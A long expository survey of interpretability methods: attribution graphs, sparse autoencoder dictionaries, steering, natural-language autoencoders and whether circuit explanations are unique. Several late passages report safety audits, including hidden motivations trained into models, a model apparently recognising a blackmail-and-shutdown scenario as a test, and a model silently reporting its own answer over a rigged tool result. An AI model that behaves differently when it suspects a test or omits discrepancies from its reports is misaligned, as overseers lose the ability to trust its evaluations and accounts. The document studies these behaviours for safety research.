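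The experiments on the real model are the main reason to believe the graphs, but some provide weaker evidence than they seem to. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects they measure before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Effects on later features and on the final output can disagree, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the output. The graph could also contain steps that the model doesn't take. A cross-layer feature can write directly to any later layer, so a chain of several steps in the model might appear in the substitute as a single step.

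The error terms represent the parts of the model's computation that the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the attention heads moved it there. Wang and colleagues explained much of the attention but not the feed-forward blocks, so neither study covers a whole computation, even for one sentence.

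Each graph also describes only a single prompt. To learn whether the model handles 47 + 25 in the same way, a researcher has to draw another graph or find connections that hold across many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such connections by computing the fixed weights between features. Many of the strongest connections had no effect in practice because they linked features that are never active together. The results were clearer when they accounted for how often features are active together, or looked only at small sums. No one has traced Haiku's development, as Nanda and colleagues did for the clock network, to find out why training led it to estimate and look up digits instead of carrying.

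### Replications and sparser models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since published replications and extensions of the method on the website Neuronpedia, with contributors from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the same two substitutes, one that runs entirely on features and one that adds corrections for a particular prompt. This work makes it easier for outsiders to check the results, though replications that use the same kind of substitute miss the same things.

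Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. To learn what a neuron in an ordinary transformer responds to, a researcher may have to consider a thousand inputs. If only five of its input weights are nonzero, there are only five to consider. Gao and colleagues then removed everything that a given task didn't need, which left much smaller circuits than the same procedure gives in ordinary models that predict text equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes this as interpretability by design, along with methods that make a model's features or attention sparse during training.

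A circuit in such a model is made of the model's own weights, so researchers don't have to rely on a substitute model that may be inaccurate or set aside an error term. But the circuit explains the sparse model, and companies deploy dense ones. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights make a model less capable for its size, and that circuits were hard to keep readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have early results on linking sparse models to existing dense ones. Without such a link, learning how a sparse model closes quotation marks would only give researchers a reason to look for the same method in a dense model.

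## Feature dictionaries: naming what a model represents

Lindsey and colleagues drew their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku using features instead of neurons, so a path from "Texas" to "Austin" is only as informative as the labels on its features. Every network is already divided into neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short label fits this neuron, and someone who knows it is active still can't tell which of the four the model is processing.

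### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for this is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A vector of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If each feature had its own such direction, a researcher could read off any feature without picking up the others, but the model could represent only 1,000 features. It can represent far more if the directions are slightly off perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical.

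Superposition causes interference, because a reading of one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If 20 others are active at full strength, these stray contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.14, which a threshold can filter out. If 500 are active, they add up to about 0.7 and make the reading unreliable. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. It is reasonable to expect this of language, since any one sentence concerns very few of the things a model has learned about.

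It also explains the polysemantic neurons. A neuron's activation is one coordinate of the vector, and many feature directions have some component along that coordinate, so the neuron responds to all of those features.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It converts an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the standard form:

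f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_e belongs to one feature and measures how far x points in that feature's direction. The b terms are constants that shift the results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is a feature's direction, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to the feature activations. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise the loss

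L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the copy and the second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant, λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher copy. Nothing in the loss specifies what the features should be about.

A two-dimensional example shows what the method can recover. Take three feature directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)
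d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of the three directions overlap by −0.5. In this example, the constants are zero, and the encoder and decoder use the same three directions. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then x = d₁. Its overlaps with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into f = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns d₁ exactly. Three features fit into two dimensions without error, as long as no two are active together.

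Suppose the first two features are active at strength 1, so that x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The overlap with d₁ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as is the overlap with d₂, and the overlap with d₃ is −1. The encoder therefore gives f = (0.5, 0.5, 0). These are the right features at half their strength, so the decoder returns half of x. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and x is zero, so no method could recover them.

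The penalty on f also reduces accuracy somewhat. If a feature has strength 1 and the autoencoder gives it an activation of t, the loss is (1 − t)² + λt, which is lowest at t = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets an activation of 0. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations instead of penalising their sum.

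### Where the labels come from

Training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. To name a feature, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, pick out the passages where the feature is most active and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Neuronpedia publishes descriptions made this way.

Researchers commonly score a description in two ways. *Predictive accuracy* measures how well it predicts the feature's activations on text that the describer hasn't seen. *Generative accuracy* measures whether new text written to fit the description activates the feature. Han and colleagues found that descriptions written in a single pass often had low generative accuracy. For features at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Neuronpedia's method scored 0.52 on prediction and 0.12 on generation.

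Their alternative, SAGE, has a language model write four candidate descriptions from the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly. The model then writes test sentences and revises the descriptions based on how strongly the feature activates on them. At the same layer, SAGE scored 0.68 and 0.67. The tests tended to narrow the descriptions. Neuronpedia described one feature of Qwen3-4b as responding to English contractions with "n't", but it responded to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't". A feature of Gemma-2-2b for locks in multithreaded code stayed inactive on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door. Some features remained hard to predict, and at layer 11 of Qwen3-4b, SAGE raised generative accuracy only from 0.12 to 0.23. These averages come from just ten features per layer.

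Both scores concern what makes a feature active. Han and colleagues reasonably describe generative accuracy as a test of causal validity, but it tests whether the text activates the feature, not how the feature affects the model's output. A description could score perfectly on both measures even if later layers don't use the feature, just as a probe can detect information the model never uses. Arad and colleagues (2025) found that some features mainly capture patterns in the input, while others have an effect on the output that a person can understand.

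### Steering with a feature

To find out what a feature does, a researcher can add its direction to the residual stream and let the model carry on. This is called steering:

new x = x + γ · f_max · d

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, f_max is its highest activation on some collection of text, and γ sets the strength.

The best-known case is from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which mentioned the bridge in conversations about almost anything.

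From the label alone, one can predict only that the feature will be active on text about the bridge. Steering showed that later layers use the direction and that its effect on the output relates to the bridge. But the experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum, a level it never reaches in ordinary use, so it doesn't show how much the direction contributes when someone asks about San Francisco. Few people would have predicted from the label that steering would make the model claim to *be* the bridge.

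A bridge is also an easy case because it is a specific object with a name. Researchers want to use dictionaries to identify more abstract properties, such as whether a model is reasoning.

### Features said to mark reasoning

Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing how strongly features activate on worked solutions and on ordinary text. But worked solutions also have their own style, full of phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such features respond to the reasoning or the wording.

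Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect sparse autoencoders to pick up the wording rather than the reasoning. Suppose that "wait" always adds a component of strength 1 along a single direction. The reasoning takes a different form each time, so its component has the same overall size but is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.1 in each. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.2, the sparse code that minimises the loss has a value of 0.9 for the cue and zero for everything else. In a more general version of the argument, the amount of the reasoning component that survives falls exponentially with the number of directions. Trained autoencoders are messier, and Ma and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation for their experiments.

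Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and general web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into the web text, for example three single words or one three-word phrase. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 combinations they report most fully, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, meaning that the average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

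For 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, search for counterexamples in up to ten rounds. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and it paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most, keeping their meaning. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached at least half of the feature's highest activation on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that activation. The search found counterexamples for all 248 features. Many of them responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to the formal tone of "We are given".

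This is good evidence against reading such features as detectors of reasoning, but the standard is strict, since a persistent search would probably also find exceptions to labels that most people would accept. Ma and colleagues also cut their texts into pieces of 64 tokens, which leaves little room for a chain of reasoning to develop, and they note that reasoning could be spread over many features.

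Their steering experiment is less informative. They added three of the features, one at a time, at twice their maximum. Accuracy on a mathematics competition stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20% and 10% with the others. On a set of hard science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They call the changes minimal in their abstract, but some of the drops are large. Adding a feature that strongly may damage the model regardless of what the feature represents.

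### One feature in many contexts

Even a feature with an accurate label may not have the same effect every time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with three kinds of dictionary of about 65,000 features each. They took up to 64 contexts in which a feature was active, removed it at its natural strength and recorded how the score of every token in the vocabulary changed. To avoid counting the dictionary's errors in reconstructing the activation, they compared the reconstruction with and without the feature.

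Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same line, the feature's decoder direction. Later layers process that change together with the rest of the prompt, so its effect on the output can vary. Hoang and colleagues measured the similarity between each pair of effects. The similarity is 1 if both effects raise and lower the same tokens in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A feature with a high average similarity pushes the output in a stable direction, as one might have assumed the bridge feature does.

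They chose which features to test using the distinction between values and pointers in programming. A value-like feature is tied to a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. They selected as pointer-like the features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts in a copying, matching, rule-following or translation task.

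These features affect the model's answers. In one task, the prompt assigned made-up labels to sets of words and the model had to give the right label. When the researchers removed nine features from one dictionary, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that were about equally active left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Yet of 239 pointer-like selections across the tasks and dictionaries, only three pushed the output in one stable direction.

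The value-like features did only slightly better on this test. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 had a single stable direction. But 14% to 36% of them, depending on the dictionary, had effects confined to a few directions, which was rare among the pointer-like features. Some of the value-like features may have had little to do with countries, since the selection procedure kept 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 features in one dictionary for that attribute alone.

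The pointer-like result is less damaging than it sounds, because a feature can do the same thing in every prompt while affecting different output words. A feature that helps to copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, and a test for a fixed set of output words will count that as inconsistency. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where attention heads passed along a position in the sentence, so the name they affected depended on the prompt. A label like "copies the next word" could therefore be right, but a reader would also need the prompt to predict the effect. The usual labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so they don't describe operations.

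### Adding effects together

Explanations usually cite several features at once, but the features' effects may not be additive. Suppose one feature alone raises the score for "Paris" by 2 and another alone raises it by 1. If a later layer needs only one of them, together they may raise the score by barely more than 2, rather than by 3.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on six behaviours such as copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features at one layer. There are 65,536 ways to keep some of these and remove the rest. They tried 384, used 256 of them to fit a simple sum and checked it against the other 128:

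predicted score = constant + the effects of the features kept

They measure the share of the variation in the model's response that the sum fails to explain. At the main layers they studied, this share was between about 1.5% and 8% in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so the effects very nearly add up. At the earliest layers they tried, between 11% and 32% was unexplained, partly because more of the network comes after them and mixes the features together.

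They also compared the features with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions, keeping the total the same. The mixtures added up less well in all 18 cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 2.2% for the features and 12% for the mixtures. This is some of the better evidence that a dictionary divides an activation in a way that suits the model's later computation.

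Steering with several features at once gave a very different result. Researchers added different combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Summing the directions' separate effects left about 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including a joint effect for every pair of directions reduced this to 39%. The directions were applied at 16 different layers, so each one changed the activations to which the next was added, and the model's own computation was already shaping those activations.

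A person who knows each feature's individual effect can therefore predict fairly well what happens when several active features are removed late in the network, but not what happens when several are added throughout it. The effects in the sum are averages fitted over many combinations, so someone who had measured each feature only on its own might predict the removals somewhat less well.

### Known and unknown concepts

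If dictionaries reveal the units a model works with, they ought to help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple linear probe trained directly on the activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. Probes limited to a few dictionary features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Hoang and colleagues cite a similar finding by Wu and colleagues (2025) that simpler methods often beat dictionary features at steering.

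Kenny Peng and colleagues replied with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Anyone who already knows which concept they want can collect labelled examples and train a probe for it. A dictionary has to cover everything in the activations at once, so it will usually be worse than a probe for any one concept. Its advantage is that nobody has to name the concept beforehand.

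Their evidence includes HypotheSAEs, a method some of the same researchers developed to find patterns in collections of text, such as what makes people click on a headline. It selects the dictionary features that best predict the outcome and has a language model describe them. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the methods they compared it with. Because these hypotheses are about headlines and readers, the result supports dictionaries more as a tool for studying text than as an explanation of a model.

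In Anthropic's auditing games, investigators try to identify a hidden motivation that researchers have trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that some interpretability tools helped investigators succeed in earlier games, mainly by leading them back to the training data responsible. A label only needs to give the investigator a hint, because the investigator then checks the data.

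The reply seems right about the division of labour. It is also a large concession, because using a feature to predict or control a model's behaviour *is* acting on a known concept once someone has named the feature.

### Descriptions in free text

A dictionary can describe an activation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) replaces the list with ordinary prose. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

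Both learn to minimise the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect:

fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from guessing the average)

When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained it to reproduce another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to the activation. This brought the fraction explained to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

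This objective doesn't require the prose to mean what it appears to mean. The two copies could have developed a code in which the choice of synonyms or the order of the paragraphs carried the information. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the text.

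The researchers also used the verbalizer's text to steer the model. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the second with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout that text and adjusted related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes clumsily.

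Adding "mouse" to the text might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but the system instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the text so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting difference vector made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, although the edit did not specify which number to give.

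Anthropic has used the method to study whether a model treats a safety test as a test, which it can't settle by asking the model. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The model didn't blackmail him or mention a test, but the verbalizer's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found similar signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

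The text is often wrong. For the rabbit couplet, it quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that does not appear in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims, broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. A LessWrong post on the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, reports that most of the names in the text were false, and that adding a reward for names that match the source made the text more accurate without spoiling the reconstruction.

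These checks work because anyone can compare the text with the prompt, but no such record exists for a claim like "the model suspects a test". The verbalizer is a capable language model. If it can tell from an activation that the story involves an engineer, an affair and a shutdown, it could infer that this is a test even if the activation doesn't contain that conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that signs of suspicion became rarer when they made scenarios more realistic, but the same would happen if the verbalizer were drawing its own conclusions. The experiment with rewards is stronger evidence because editing the claim changed what the model did.

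Anthropic therefore treats the text as a source of hypotheses. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the text repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In an auditing game, investigators without access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

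### From a vocabulary to a process

Dictionary labels and free-text descriptions can suggest what a model represents at one point in its computation. An explanation of the output also has to show how one internal state leads to another. A case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the difference.

The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code-execution tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

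They then drew an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "ends with 91" features had more influence. Unlike a list of active features, the graph implies that suppressing the "ends with 91" features should make the model report 492, which a researcher could check.

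## Whether the explanation found is the only one

If a researcher made this check and the model reported 492, the result would support the attribution graph. But passing a test is good evidence for an explanation only if competing explanations would have failed it, and this result would equally support any other account in which the "ends with 91" features help decide the answer, even one that disagreed with the graph about all the earlier steps.

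Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the explanation found for a behaviour is the only one. Papers often write of "the circuit" for a behaviour, as though there could be only one. The question comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If y = (a + b)x, measurements of x and y can show that a + b is 5, but not whether a is 1 or 2. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets an agreed standard. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "equivalence class" for the whole set of hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart. In the example above, the class is every pair of values for a and b that add up to 5.

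Having several explanations is often harmless. "The model looks up the capital at the word 'France'" and a list of the heads that do this can both be right, because they give different amounts of detail. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a published case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave seemingly valid explanations of how the same model does an algorithmic task, but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

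### Exclusive-or in a tiny network

To find out how common such conflicts are, Méloux and colleagues chose a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

More than one algorithm can compute whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks for "only A" and "only B", and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

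| A, B | At least one on | Not both on | Only A on | Only B on | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always give the same answer, but changing their internal values can affect that answer differently. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the "at least one" and "not both" steps have the same values on both inputs, so swapping either of them changes nothing. But swapping in the source's value for "only B" turns it from 1 to 0, and the answer becomes 0.

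Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, or 45,543 in total across the 85 circuits.

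They also started from the two algorithms in the table and used interchange interventions to test which neurons could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The 159 are therefore places where one of the two algorithms seems to fit, while the 85 are sub-networks that are sufficient for the task.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The researchers also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates.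 Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it is hard to tell whether they would have more or fewer explanations.

Not all of these explanations are real alternatives. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude trivial variants, but some remain in the examples they print for another exclusive-or network. Four of 56 candidate formulas fitted that network. One amounts to "at least one, and not both" and another to "not (both or neither)". These two assign their steps to the same neurons with 0 and 1 reversed, so they are the same computation written in two ways. The other two formulas add a redundant step.

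Limiting labels to two-valued logic gates can also produce extra explanations, as it does for one circuit in that network. In half of the circuit's 24 printed sets of labels, a certain neuron is labelled "not both", and in the other half it is labelled "neither". The two labels differ only in where they put the cut-off between 0 and 1. Both cut-offs can work only if the neuron's activation falls into three bands, for no inputs on, one on and two on. The neuron therefore holds something like a count, which a two-valued gate can't express. If labels could describe counts, the neuron would need only one label.

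The task is also unusually easy to fit. With four possible inputs, there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable, whereas the clock network that Nanda and colleagues studied has 12,769 possible sums. More inputs give rival explanations more chances to fail. But the study shows that a perfect score on the usual tests doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks larger models avoid the problem to show why.

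### How flexible the mapping may be

In a larger network, the activations for a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often convert the activations to new coordinates, swap the values of some of those coordinates, and convert back. Sutter and colleagues call the conversion an alignment map. In most work it is linear, for instance a rotation of the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that.

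*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, some alignment map will perfectly match any given network to any given algorithm for the same task. A match therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

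The reason is roughly that, if every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's intermediate value and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map can convert back to whichever activation makes the later layers give the required answer. The map has then done the computation that a researcher using the test would attribute to the network.

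Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, in which the model chooses between two names. They trained non-linear alignment maps on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%.

Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and linear maps would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on, so success with a simple map reflects something the network has learned. As a partial remedy, researchers could report how complex their map is and what score the same kind of map achieves on an untrained network.

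### What stands in for the rest of the network

A circuit's score also depends on the values that researchers substitute for the rest of the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists options including zero, the average activation, the activation from a different input (resample ablation), and a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

To see how much the choice can matter, take the measure that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, with averages as the replacement values:

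faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) ÷ (full model − nothing)

Here "circuit" is the performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "nothing" is the performance with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0. If the circuit scores 3 when average activations replace those of the other components, its faithfulness is 75%. If the same circuit scores 2 when activations from another sentence replace them, its faithfulness is 50%.

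*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports this kind of change for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Faithfulness scores were systematically lower with resample ablation than with averages. They also depended on whether researchers ablated components or the connections between them, and they rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. The paper concludes that the original researchers might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm, with another method.

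Some of this disagreement is harmless. Replacing an activation with an average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, while replacing it with an activation from one other sentence may favour a particular wrong name. The two scores measure the effects of different replacements, so both can be correct. They conflict only when researchers leave out which replacement they used and report what they found as *the* circuit for the behaviour.

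### One model, many dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the features of sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting weights, on the same model and the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the greatest overall similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45°).

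Dictionaries of 131,000 features for one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while dictionaries of about 33,000 features for a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Dictionaries agreed more when they were smaller, were trained for longer, or used the older design with a penalty on the sum of activations. Earlier studies of small dictionaries of that older design had found more than 90% agreement.

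Features found in only one dictionary often had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its counterpart in the other dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction and responded to fragments of words. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary might never have found the first feature.

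If a model has millions of features and each dictionary finds a different sample of them, the dictionaries are incomplete but don't contradict one another. The problem is more serious if they divide up the same information differently, as Patrick Leask and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Features change with the size of the dictionary, and a second autoencoder trained on a dictionary's features can split them into more specific ones. Paulo and Belrose describe a related problem, in which a general feature for words starting with L stays inactive on "lion" because a specific feature for "lion" activates instead. So neither a large dictionary nor a small one obviously contains the model's own units.

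In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

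The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The researchers also built a new dictionary from the most stable features of many runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary.

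Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Two dictionaries may contain different directions within the same subspace, so comparing their features one by one can hide what they share. The overlap is limited evidence, because the subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and any two subspaces that large must overlap. But it suggests that a claim about a subspace is safer than one about a single unstable feature.

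Agreement between dictionaries doesn't show that they are right, however. To test whether autoencoders find the right features, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

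Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained dictionaries for real language models with partly random ones. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones; 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature; and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a city without changing others. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

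Most of the near-matches come from dictionaries that were not fully random. Their decoder directions started out random but could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. That allows a turn of 37°, enough for a direction to gain an overlap of 0.6 with a useful one. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the study's main model typically overlap by 0.02. Dictionaries with completely fixed random directions still detected concepts well, but they explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for trained ones, and were clearly worse at changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries themselves, and the evidence supports only that narrower criticism.

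### The argument from rival explanations

These findings support a general argument against relying on the usual tests.

1. An explanation of a model's mechanism should state what the model really does.
2. Incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can all pass the tests that researchers use.
3. At most one of a set of incompatible explanations states what the model really does.
4. So passing the tests is not enough to show that an explanation states what the model really does.

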